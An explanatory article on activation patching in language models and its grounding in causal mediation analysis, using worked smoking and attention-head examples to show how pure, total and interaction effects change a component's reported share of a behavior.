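# How much of a model's behavior flows through an internal pathway: mediation shares and patching recovery scores

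## The question and the four runs that answer it

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. In language models, much of this work traces a behavior, such as recalling a fact or ending a sentence with the right name, to particular parts of the network. Researchers often report the result as a percentage, saying that some part "explains 70%" of the behavior. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, computes a "Mediation Fraction" for every attention head. Attention heads are small units that carry information from one word of the input to another. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) also measures a mediated share, but describes it as "the least stable quantity in the paper" and gives no single value for it.

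The sentence about 70% is incomplete. It leaves out the fraction's numerator and denominator, as well as the comparison prompt, which is the second input the researchers measured the behavior against.

The numerator is the change in the model's output that researchers cause by intervening on the component. They can disrupt the component while the rest of the model is working and measure how much of the behavior disappears, or restore it while the rest of the model is failing and measure how much of the behavior returns. The two methods often give different results.

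The share of an effect attributed to one attention head can more than double when the denominator changes. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked the model Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30. A small edit to one neuron changed its answer from 17 to 15, and they tested how much of the edit's influence one head in a later layer carried. Replacing that head's output undid 36% of the edit's whole effect on the score they were tracking. That was 82% of what they undid by replacing the outputs of all the heads in that layer.

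The result also depends on the comparison prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Comparing it with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt finds the parts that track the language of the prompt, but may miss the parts that recall facts, because both prompts use them. The same head could therefore score high in the Louvre comparison and close to zero in the Italian one.

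### How information moves through a transformer

The models in these studies are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or fragments of words). *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and thousands in a large one, and passes it through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all gives the probabilities for the next token. The difference between two tokens' logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable.

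Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which run in parallel, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). At each position in the text, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, then moves information from them to the current position in proportion to those weights. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each position's vector separately and moves no information between positions. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much of this research uses, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

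Heads and MLPs do not replace the vector they work on. They take their input from it and add their output back to it:

stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a channel through which all the layers communicate and which does no processing of its own. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have added. Each addition stays available to all later components unless one of them cancels it.

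Information can therefore always get around a given component. Suppose a head in the ninth layer copies the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. The stream the head reads from also continues past it. Other heads in the same layer read from the same stream, and heads in later layers can fetch the name again from its original position. Elhage and colleagues describe the extreme case, a direct path on which a token's vector runs from input to output without passing through any layer. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) treats the bypass as the central fact about measurement in these models, because the architecture guarantees one for every component. The wiring diagram doesn't show a head's share of a behavior, so researchers have to measure it by experiment.

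### Patching one run into another

That experiment is called activation patching. Activations are the intermediate values a model computes, such as the output of one attention head at one position. Patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into a run on a different input.

A standard test case is the indirect object task, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. An example of a clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the model's run on it is the clean run. The right next token is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. A corrupted prompt replaces the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie bought flowers for". The grammar stays the same, but no name occurs twice, so nothing singles out one name as the answer. The paper used only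 single-token names, which keeps the two prompts aligned position by position.

The experiment also needs an outcome score that measures how strongly the model shows the behavior. This is usually a difference of logits, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts of this type, Wang and colleagues found a mean score of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda stress that taking a difference also cancels out the contribution of a component that merely makes names in general more likely, since it raises both logits. Researchers compute the same score in the corrupted run, where it should be near zero because neither name occurs in the prompt.

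For a single head, the full procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt. Save the head's output and record the outcome score.
2. Do the same with the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but when the computation reaches the head, overwrite its output with the saved clean one. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual, and record the score.
4. Run the clean prompt again, this time overwriting the head's output with the saved corrupted one, and record the score.

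Heimersheim and Nanda call the operation in step 3 denoising and the one in step 4 noising. Neither changes the model's weights or freezes the rest of the network. Components after the head take their input from a stream that mixes material from both prompts, and any resulting change in their behavior counts toward the head's effect.

Besides heads, researchers use the same procedure to patch whole layers, single directions in the vector space, connections between two components, and sets of any of these. A general term for the part being tested is "pathway".

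### The same head at 10% and at 70%

Write Y for the outcome score and give it two digits. The first digit stands for the rest of the model, 1 if it runs on the clean prompt and 0 if it runs on the corrupted one. The second digit stands for the pathway in the same way. Y01 is then the score from step 3, a clean pathway in a corrupted run, and Y10 is the score from step 4. With made-up numbers, the four runs might come out like this:

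| | Pathway clean | Pathway corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest of the model clean** | Y11 = 10 | Y10 = 3 |
| **Rest of the model corrupted** | Y01 = 1 | Y00 = 0 |

Changing the prompt from corrupted to clean raises the score from 0 to 10. This difference, Y11 minus Y00, is the total effect, and it serves as the denominator.

Step 3 puts the clean pathway into the corrupted run, which raises the score from 0 to 1 and gives (1 − 0) / 10 = 10%. Step 4 puts the corrupted pathway into the clean run, which lowers the score from 10 to 3 and gives (10 − 3) / 10 = 70%. Both calculations use the same head, prompts, outcome score and denominator, but a researcher who ran only step 3 would call the head a minor contributor, while one who ran only step 4 would call it the main one.

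Both answers are calculated correctly, but they differ because the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is computing at the time. If the head simply accounted for 10% of the behavior, the rest of the model should produce the other 90% without it, but the score is only 3 out of 10 when the head is corrupted.

Real models show gaps of this kind, which can run in either direction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ran all four combinations on 1,000 prompt pairs from the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with three-name corrupted prompts. One head, number 9 in layer 9, helps to copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Putting its clean output into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575 on average, while removing it from the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. The head therefore looks almost nine times as important when measured by repair as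 when measured by damage.

Both kinds of number appear in current papers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports how far patching restores the original behavior as a percent recovery, where the corrupted run is 0% and the clean run is 100%. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a 4-billion-parameter model that govern its choices between sooner and later rewards. The attention output of layer 24 was the only attention component to score above 0.5. That score measures how much corrupting a component disrupts the choice, so it is not directly comparable to a percent recovery.

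### From aspirin to attention heads

The four runs come from causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these methods to the internal components of language models. They explained the idea with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug acts on a disease, but it also gives some patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches affects the disease too. Aspirin is the intermediate variable in this example, and Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads the same way.

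They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. After "The man said that", the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure how much a neuron contributes to this shift, they left "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it takes for "man", and recorded how much the ratio of the two probabilities changed. Researchers can run a model under both conditions and any mixture of the two, whereas a patient in a clinical trial either took the drug or did not.

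The method then spread through the causal tracing of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens to damage the prediction "Seattle", and then restored one internal state at a time. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state in layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points, or 47%. This share measures repair, because it is calculated from the clean run, the corrupted run and the corrupted run with one clean state. It does not use the fourth combination, the clean run with one corrupted state.

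Researchers still use causal tracing. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) applied the same three runs to a model that accepts spoken questions and found much weaker effects for speech than for text. But according to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, noising is now the default way to measure the importance of components in transformers, so a share computed from the 2022 results and one from a recent paper may well come from opposite experiments.

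## Natural direct and indirect effects

Restoring a component and removing it can give different results because they measure two different indirect effects. Epidemiologists were separating these effects in the early 1990s, while studying how much of an exposure's effect on a disease passes through an intermediate condition. They usually estimated the rest, the direct effect, by adjusting for the intermediate condition. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that this adjustment can give a biased estimate.

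Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, describe a trial in which researchers randomly assign smokers to quit or continue smoking, check a month later who has high blood pressure, and then count heart attacks. Smoking is the exposure and heart attack is the outcome. Blood pressure is the mediator, the variable through which part of the effect may pass.

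Suppose, with invented figures and a follow-up of twenty years, that 20% of the people who quit have high blood pressure, compared with 60% of those who go on smoking. If researchers could set both smoking and blood pressure, they would find these risks of a heart attack:

| | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **Quit** | 5% | 10% |
| **Smoke** | 12% | 32% |

The overall risk for people who quit is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%. For people who keep smoking, it is 0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 32% = 24%. The total effect of smoking is therefore 18 percentage points.

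### Giving everyone the same blood pressure

The simplest way to isolate the direct effect is to give everyone the same blood pressure, m, and compare smoking with quitting. The result is the controlled direct effect:

CDE(m) = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

Y(1, m) is the risk if people smoke and have blood pressure m, and Y(0, m) is the risk if they quit and have blood pressure m. In the example, the controlled direct effect is 12 − 5 = 7 points at normal blood pressure and 32 − 10 = 22 points at high blood pressure. Because the effect depends on blood pressure, researchers who report it have to say which blood pressure they chose.

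The controlled direct effect has no indirect counterpart. Holding a variable constant blocks the routes that run through it, but Pearl (2001) points out in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that the direct route runs through no variable that researchers could hold constant. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't produce an indirect effect either. The remainder is 11 points at normal blood pressure and −4 points at high blood pressure, even though high blood pressure raises the risk for both smokers and quitters. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) warn in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* that this remainder has no meaningful causal interpretation when exposure and mediator interact, as they do here.

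### Blood pressure as it would have been

The natural direct effect compares smoking with quitting while holding each person's blood pressure at the level it would have had after quitting, which can differ from person to person. One smoker with high blood pressure might have had normal blood pressure had she quit, so the comparison uses her risk as a smoker with normal blood pressure. Another would have had high blood pressure either way, so the comparison uses his risk as a smoker with high blood pressure.

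The notation for this is Y(1, M(0)). M(0) is a person's blood pressure after quitting, and Y(1, M(0)) is the same person's outcome if they smoke but have that blood pressure. Statisticians call this outcome a nested counterfactual because one hypothetical value is inside another. Nobody is in this condition, since a person who smokes has the blood pressure that they have when smoking.

Pearl defends the quantity with the drug and aspirin example. A manufacturer that wants to stop the drug from causing headaches needs to know whether the drug would still work. Patients would still take aspirin for other reasons, in different amounts, so the manufacturer can't find out from a comparison at one fixed dose. For smoking, the equivalent would be a treatment that cancels the rise in blood pressure due to smoking without affecting any other cause of high blood pressure.

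If people's blood pressure after quitting is unrelated to how they would react to smoking, the example already contains the numbers for the nested outcome. Eighty percent of people would smoke with normal blood pressure and 20% with high blood pressure, which gives a risk of 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 32% = 16%. The opposite mixture, in which people quit but have the blood pressure of smokers, gives 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 10% = 8%. In the two-digit notation for the four runs of a model, with smoking as the first digit and blood pressure as the second, the results are:

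| | Blood pressure as if smoking | Blood pressure as if quit |
|---|---|---|
| **Smoke** | Y11 = 24% | Y10 = 16% |
| **Quit** | Y01 = 8% | Y00 = 6% |

### Two direct effects, two indirect effects

Each effect now has two versions, because researchers can measure it from either starting point:

- The pure direct effect (PDE) is Y10 − Y00 = 10 points. Smoking changes while blood pressure stays as it would be after quitting.
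- The total direct effect (TDE) is Y11 − Y01 = 16 points. Smoking changes while blood pressure stays as it would be under smoking.
- The pure indirect effect (PIE) is Y01 − Y00 = 2 points. Blood pressure changes in people who have quit.
- The total indirect effect (TIE) is Y11 − Y10 = 8 points. Blood pressure changes in people who smoke.

Both ways of splitting the total effect (TE) follow from adding and subtracting one of the mixed outcomes. With Y10:

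TE = Y11 − Y00 = (Y11 − Y10) + (Y10 − Y00) = TIE + PDE = 8 + 10

With Y01:

TE = Y11 − Y00 = (Y11 − Y01) + (Y01 − Y00) = TDE + PIE = 16 + 2

These identities hold for any four numbers, and each pairs a pure effect with a total one. The two pure effects add up to 12 points, which is 6 less than the 18, and the two total effects add up to 24, which is 6 more. This 6-point difference is the interaction between smoking and blood pressure.

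Pearl describes a patient for whom the pure and total versions of each effect differ as much as possible. The patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. An untreated patient takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing, so the pure direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the pure indirect effect is zero too. But the patient recovers when given the drug, and the total direct and total indirect effects each equal the whole recovery.

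The manual for *mediate*, a command in the statistics package Stata, recommends choosing a split based on which effect researchers already assume exists. If they assume a direct effect and want to know whether there is also an indirect one, they should use PDE and TIE. If they assume an indirect effect and want to know whether there is also a direct one, they should use PIE and TDE. Researchers who assume neither should report both splits.

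### One name for two quantities

Robins and Greenland introduced the terms "pure" and "total", and Pearl introduced "natural". Pearl's natural direct effect is the pure direct effect, and his 2001 formula for the natural indirect effect gives the pure indirect effect, because it changes the mediator while the exposure stays absent. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) correctly describes the natural direct effect as the pure one renamed, but it wrongly describes the natural indirect effect as the total one renamed.

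Most later writers use "natural indirect effect" for the total version. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) does so, and adds that one could also define the effect with the treatment fixed at 0. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele also does so, according to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, who follow the same convention in their work on transformers. A review of VanderWeele's book, *Causation, mediation and explanation*, lists the pure and total names as well. Stata's manual lists the effects under the heading "Pearl's labeling of effects", although its natural indirect effect is the one Pearl did not define. Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues (2021), in *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, avoid the ambiguity by combining "natural" with "pure" or "total" in the same name.

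| Effect | Pearl | VanderWeele | Stata | Rijnhart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDE = Y10 − Y00 | natural direct effect | pure direct effect | natural direct effect | pure natural direct effect |
| TDE = Y11 − Y01 | no separate name | total direct effect | total natural direct effect | total natural direct effect |
| PIE = Y01 − Y00 | natural indirect effect | pure indirect effect | pure natural indirect effect | pure natural indirect effect |
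| TIE = Y11 − Y10 | no separate name | total, or natural, indirect effect | natural indirect effect | total natural indirect effect |

Pearl writes the two unnamed quantities as effects of changing from exposed to unexposed, with the sign flipped. From here on, PDE, TDE, PIE and TIE have the meanings in the left-hand column, and "natural" appears only where a source's own wording matters.

### What researchers have to assume

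The figure of 16% for Y10 came from combining two groups of people, those who quit and those who smoked. Written out, the calculation is:

Y10 = Σ P(heart attack | smoke, blood pressure m) × P(blood pressure m | quit), summed over the values of m

This mediation formula gives the right answer only under certain assumptions:

1. Nothing unmeasured affects both smoking and heart attacks. Random assignment to smoking or quitting ensures this.
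2. Nothing unmeasured affects both smoking and blood pressure. Random assignment ensures this too.
3. Nothing unmeasured affects both blood pressure and heart attacks. Random assignment of smoking doesn't help, because nobody assigned the blood pressure. Kidney disease, for example, can raise both, so researchers need to measure it and adjust for it.
4. Smoking does not affect any variable that in turn affects both blood pressure and heart attacks. If smoking causes inflammation, and inflammation raises both blood pressure and the risk of a heart attack, the assumption fails, even if the researchers measured the inflammation.
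5. A person's blood pressure after quitting is independent of whether that person would have a heart attack if they smoked at any given blood pressure. In symbols, M(0) is independent of Y(1, m) for every m. This is cross-world independence, since M(0) belongs to a world in which the person quit and Y(1, m) to a world in which the person smoked.

Researchers also need people at every relevant combination of smoking and blood pressure, and they need consistency, meaning that hypothetical outcomes match the ones they observe under the same conditions. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) adds a cross-world form of consistency. If a person's blood pressure would be 120 after quitting, then smoking with "the blood pressure of a quitter" has to give the same outcome as smoking with a blood pressure of 120.

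Rijnhart and colleagues, like many others, treat cross-world independence as another name for the fourth assumption, that no confounder is affected by the exposure. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show that the two are equivalent only in a particular class of models, which Pearl favors. In these models, the outside influences on each variable are independent of those on the others, even across different hypothetical worlds. Without that condition, cross-world independence can fail even when all the other assumptions hold.

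### Why no trial on people can check it

A trial records blood pressure after quitting in one person and heart attacks while smoking in another, but cross-world independence concerns how the two are related in the same person.

Suppose that the 20% of people whose blood pressure would be high even after quitting are also unusually vulnerable. If they smoked and had high blood pressure, 52% of them would have a heart attack, compared with 27% of everyone else. The average is still 32%. Suppose also that while smoking, the vulnerable people are no more likely than others to have high blood pressure. Every trial then produces the same figures as before, including trials that set both smoking and blood pressure. But the true Y10 is now 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 52% = 20%, so the pure direct effect is 14 points instead of 10, and the total indirect effect is 4 instead of 8.

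Andrews and Didelez give a medical example of this kind. Knee replacement may improve older people's quality of life partly by letting them walk faster. They imagine a genetic marker that damages natural knees, and so slows people down only if they don't have surgery. It also causes bad scarring, which lowers quality of life only if they do have surgery. Among patients who had surgery, the marker doesn't affect walking speed, and among those who didn't, it affects quality of life only through walking speed, so neither group shows confounding between walking speed and quality of life. But walking speed without surgery and quality of life after surgery both depend on the marker, so they are not independent. No study has found a marker with all these properties, though genes do influence scarring and walking speed in later life.

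To see how much error such a marker could cause, they tested the mediation formula under 327,680 combinations of parameters. For a yes-or-no outcome, the largest error in the natural direct effect over the realistic range was about 0.04, a relative difference of almost 70%. They also give limits on the effect that hold without cross-world independence. In the smoking example, these limits are −6 and 26 points for the pure direct effect. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty doesn't come from the number of patients.

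A direct check would require what Robins and Greenland called a crossover trial without carryover effects. Researchers would have a person quit smoking, record the person's blood pressure, return the person to the original state, and then have the same person smoke with blood pressure held at the recorded value. This is impossible when the outcome is a heart attack. An ordinary crossover trial, in which people smoke in one period and quit in another, would give M(0), M(1), Y00 and Y11 for each person but neither of the mixed outcomes.

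Robins and Richardson report a dispute about whether natural direct and indirect effects belong in science. Critics in the tradition of Karl Popper argue that a theory is not scientific if it yields a number no experiment could refute. Pearl answered with a scenario in which a randomized experiment does measure the natural direct effect. Robins and Richardson show that this works because the scenario implicitly splits the exposure into separate parts. If nicotine acted on the heart only through blood pressure, and the rest of the smoke acted only by other routes, a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would measure the pure direct effect of smoking. Whether such a split is realistic depends on the biology, but people can use evidence to argue about it.

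Other researchers avoid cross-world assumptions by defining a different quantity. They assign each smoker a blood pressure drawn at random from those of the people who quit. Andrews and Didelez note that the resulting direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) still ranks the cross-world assumption as the most controversial one in mediation analysis.

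### The recanting witness

Researchers sometimes want to know the effect along one route instead of the whole effect through a mediator. Pearl calls this a path-specific effect. It is the change in the outcome when the exposure changes along the chosen arrows of a causal diagram, while every other arrow carries the value it would have had without the exposure.

Such effects raise a problem that takes only four variables to show:

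smoking → inflammation → blood pressure → heart attack

inflammation → heart attack

To measure the effect along the upper route only, researchers need blood pressure to respond to a smoker's inflammation while the heart responds, along the lower arrow, to the inflammation of someone who quit. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable like inflammation a recanting witness, because it has to take one value on one path and a different value on the other.

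The calculation needs to know how inflammation under smoking and inflammation after quitting go together in the same person. A simplified version of their proof uses two populations, each made up of three equally large groups:

| | Population A: inflammation if quit / if smoking | Population B: inflammation if quit / if smoking |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | no / yes | yes / yes |
| **Group 2** | no / yes | no / yes |
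| **Group 3** | yes / no | no / no |

In a trial of either population, one third of the people who quit and two thirds of those who smoke would have inflammation. Suppose that blood pressure is high exactly when there is inflammation, and that either one causes a heart attack. Suppose also that each person's blood pressure responds to the inflammation they would have if they smoked, while their heart responds directly to the inflammation they would have if they quit. Then everyone in population A has a heart attack, since each group has inflammation in one condition or the other. In population B, everyone does except group 3, which has inflammation in neither condition. The risk after quitting is one third in both populations, so the effect along the upper route is 67 percentage points in population A and 33 in population B, although no experiment on these variables can tell the populations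 apart.

Avin and colleagues prove that trials cannot determine a path-specific effect if some variable receives the exposure along a chosen path and then reaches the outcome both along a chosen path and along an excluded one. Such a variable is called a recanting witness. If there is none and the diagram leaves out no common causes, trials are enough. Their example is AZT, an HIV drug. In their diagram, AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics that patients take for it. Excluding the effect of antibiotics on survival therefore makes pneumonia a recanting witness. AZT also causes headaches, but these affect survival only through painkillers, so researchers can exclude the effect of painkillers.

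The rule also explains the fourth assumption in the list. In the smoking example, the pure direct effect compares smoking with quitting while blood pressure stays at the value it would have if the person quit. If inflammation affects both blood pressure and the heart, it has to take its quitting value for blood pressure and its smoking value for the heart. Measuring inflammation in the trial doesn't reveal both values for any one person.

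### What changes in a neural network

Unlike a patient, a language model can be run under all four conditions. Its weights stay fixed, so no run affects the next, and each pair of prompts amounts to a crossover trial without carryover. Y10, the outcome no smoker ever experiences, can therefore be measured directly in a model.

Most of the assumptions are then unnecessary. The researchers set both the prompt and the head's output, and these and the weights determine the logits, so no hidden variable can confound the comparison. They don't need cross-world independence either, because they measure Y10 for each pair of prompts instead of assembling it from averages over different groups.

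Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every component, because it bypasses all of them. If researchers patch a late head with its corrupted output during a clean run, an early head's corrupted output influences the answer through the patched head, while its clean output influences the answer through the stream. They take this as a reason to doubt that patching isolates what a single component contributes. However, the theorem of Avin and colleagues is about what researchers can determine from trials when nobody sees both values of the witness in the same individual. In a network, researchers can record both values. They can also compute Pearl's path-specific effects directly, by choosing whether each connection carries the clean or the corrupted value. The doubt is therefore about how to interpret the effect, which has a definite value.

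Researchers still have to choose which effect to measure. For the invented head with Y11 = 10, Y10 = 3, Y01 = 1 and Y00 = 0, the PIE is 1 and the TIE is 7, while the PDE is 3 and the TDE is 9. Replacing the head's output with the same fixed value, such as zero, in both the clean and the corrupted run gives a controlled direct effect, which may differ from all four. The total version of an effect is not always larger than the pure version. For head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the PIE was almost nine times the TIE.

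The meaning of "through" a component also remains open. The direct effect of a prompt covers every route that avoids the chosen head, including routes through all the other heads and MLPs. The indirect effect covers everything that reaches the answer through the head, including information that earlier components computed and the head only passed on. A head that copies a name can therefore have a large indirect effect even though other heads determined which name to copy.

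## Interaction between a pathway and the rest of the system

In the smoking example, the total indirect effect exceeds the pure one by 8 − 2 = 6 points, and the total direct effect exceeds the pure one by 16 − 10 = 6 points. The two gaps always match, as the four outcomes show:

TIE − PIE = (Y11 − Y10) − (Y01 − Y00)

TDE − PDE = (Y11 − Y01) − (Y10 − Y00)

Without the brackets, both lines give the same expression, the interaction:

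INT = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00

Since TIE equals PIE + INT, the identity TE = TIE + PDE becomes:

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

VanderWeele published this three-way decomposition in 2013. It gives 18 = 2 + 10 + 6 for smoking and 10 = 1 + 3 + 6 for the invented attention head, where Y11 = 10, Y10 = 3, Y01 = 1 and Y00 = 0.

INT is the score gained by making both the pathway and the rest of the model clean, beyond the sum of what each adds alone. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014) use the same contrast for two separate exposures, neither of which has to be a mediator. In the invented model, a clean head alone adds 1 point and a clean remainder alone adds 3, so the clean run would score 4 if these effects simply added. It scores 10, so INT is 6 points.

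An equation for the score makes this explicit. Let r be 1 if the rest of the model is clean and 0 if it is corrupted, and let p be the same for the pathway:

Y = Y00 + PDE × r + PIE × p + INT × r × p

The last term is zero unless r and p are both 1. INT can also be negative, which means the combined effect of the two changes is less than the sum of their separate effects.

### Three models with the same total effect

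Suppose that three models all score 10 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, but differ in the two mixed runs:

| | Y01 | Y10 | PIE | PDE | INT | Share by PIE | Share by TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Additive** | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| **AND** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| **OR** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 100% | 0% |

In the additive model, the head raises the right answer's lead by 4 and the other components raise it by 6, each regardless of what the other does. So restoring the head and removing it both give it a 40% share. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* states the general rule that natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect if there is no interaction.

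In the AND model, the score rises only if the pathway and the rest of the system are both clean. For example, the head might copy a name to the end of the sentence, while a later layer outputs that name only if other components have marked it as the answer. Similarly, Pearl's patient recovers only with both the drug and aspirin.

In the OR model, either part is enough to produce the behavior. For example, two heads might fetch the same name when later layers need only one copy. Restoring one head to a corrupted run then brings back the whole behavior, while removing it from a clean run changes nothing. The two pure effects add up to 20, and the interaction of −10 reduces the total to 10. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small partly fits this pattern, since its measured effects of 0.294 and 2.575 imply an interaction of about −2.3.

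A single mixed run can't distinguish these cases from simpler ones. If removing a head from the clean run lowers the score from 10 to 0, the head's share by TIE is 100%. The head may carry the whole behavior by itself, or it may do nothing by itself, as in the AND model. To tell which, we need the other mixed run, with a clean head in a corrupted model. That run's score, Y01, is 10 in the first case, where there is no interaction, and 0 in the second.

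### Who owns the interaction

If the shares of the pathway and the rest have to add up to 100%, researchers must assign the interaction to one of them or divide it between them. We can see what the standard formulas do by going from the corrupted run to the clean run in two steps, changing one part at a time. In the AND model, the score stays at 0 after the first change and rises to 10 after the second, so the whole effect is attributed to the part that changes last, whereas in the OR model it is attributed to the part that changes first.

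In the identity TE = TIE + PDE, the rest of the model is changed first and the pathway second, so INT is assigned to the pathway. In TE = TDE + PIE, the order is reversed and INT is assigned to the rest. The order is only a convention of the calculation, because an ordinary clean run never has one part clean and the other corrupted.

Reading the weights wouldn't determine the head's share either. Suppose researchers find a unit in a later layer of the AND model that multiplies a signal from the head by a signal from elsewhere. They would then know where and how the model combines the two signals, and they could predict all four runs. But they would still have no reason to assign the head any particular share of the product, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its length.

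The choice of starting point matters too. The earlier equation starts from the corrupted run and adds what becomes clean. Researchers could equally start from the clean run and subtract what becomes corrupted. If r′ and p′ are 1 when the rest and the pathway are corrupted, the same four scores fit this equation:

Y = Y11 − TDE × r′ − TIE × p′ + INT × r′ × p′

INT has the same value as before, but the separate effects are now the total effects, which include the interaction that the pure effects leave out. The labels AND and OR also swap, because if the behavior requires both parts to be clean, corrupting either one makes it fail.

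An even split of the interaction treats both parts alike and gives shares that add up to 100%. The pathway gets the average of PIE and TIE, which is 5 points in the AND model, in the OR model and in an additive model where each part contributes 5. Its share is 50% in all three, although removing it would destroy the behavior in the AND model, halve it in the additive model and leave it intact in the OR model.

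### The four-way decomposition

Researchers who hold a mediator at a fixed value need a further term. VanderWeele's four-way decomposition of 2014, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* (2022) restates for a mediator with any number of values, adds the controlled direct effect at a chosen value m:

TE = CDE(m) + INTref(m) + INTmed + PIE

- The controlled direct effect, CDE(m) = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), involves neither mediation nor interaction.
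- The reference interaction, INTref(m) = Y10 − Y00 − Y(1, m) + Y(0, m), involves interaction but no mediation. It arises when the mediator differs from m even without the exposure.
- The mediated interaction, INTmed = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00, involves both. It is the same quantity as INT.
- The pure indirect effect, PIE = Y01 − Y00, involves mediation but no interaction.

In the smoking example, the controlled direct effect is 7 points with blood pressure fixed at normal, and smoking adds 15 points more than that when blood pressure is high. The reference interaction is 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, because 20% of people who quit would have high blood pressure anyway. Smoking raises that share from 20% to 60%, so the mediated interaction is 0.4 × 15 = 6 points. High blood pressure adds 5 points to the risk of people who don't smoke, so the pure indirect effect is 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. The four components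 add up to the total effect, 7 + 3 + 6 + 2 = 18 points.

If researchers instead fix blood pressure at the high level, the controlled direct effect becomes 22 and the reference interaction becomes −12. The other two components stay at 6 and 2, because m does not appear in their formulas.

Now suppose that m is M(0), the value the mediator takes without the exposure. Then Y(1, m) is Y10 and Y(0, m) is Y00, so the reference interaction is:

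INTref = Y10 − Y00 − Y10 + Y00 = 0

The controlled direct effect is then Y10 − Y00, which is the PDE, and the four-way decomposition reduces to the three-way one. This happens when a patching experiment replaces a head's output with its value from the corrupted prompt.

The reference interaction reappears if researchers replace the head's output with a different value, such as zero. They then need two more runs, one clean and one corrupted, both with the head's output set to zero. If the invented model scored 5 and 1 in these runs, the controlled direct effect would be 5 − 1 = 4 and the reference interaction would be 3 − 4 = −1. The decomposition would be 10 = 4 − 1 + 6 + 1.

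An example in the manual for the statistics software SAS uses 93,292 records from US infant mortality data for 2003 to study how a mother's smoking affects her baby's risk of dying within a year, with low birth weight as the mediator. After adjustment for the mother's age, race, education, marital status and drinking, smoking raised the risk by about 71%. The mediated share of this increase was 48.7% with the mediated interaction included and 46.0% without it. The mediated interaction was only 2.7% of the total effect, so counting it in the mediated share makes little difference here.

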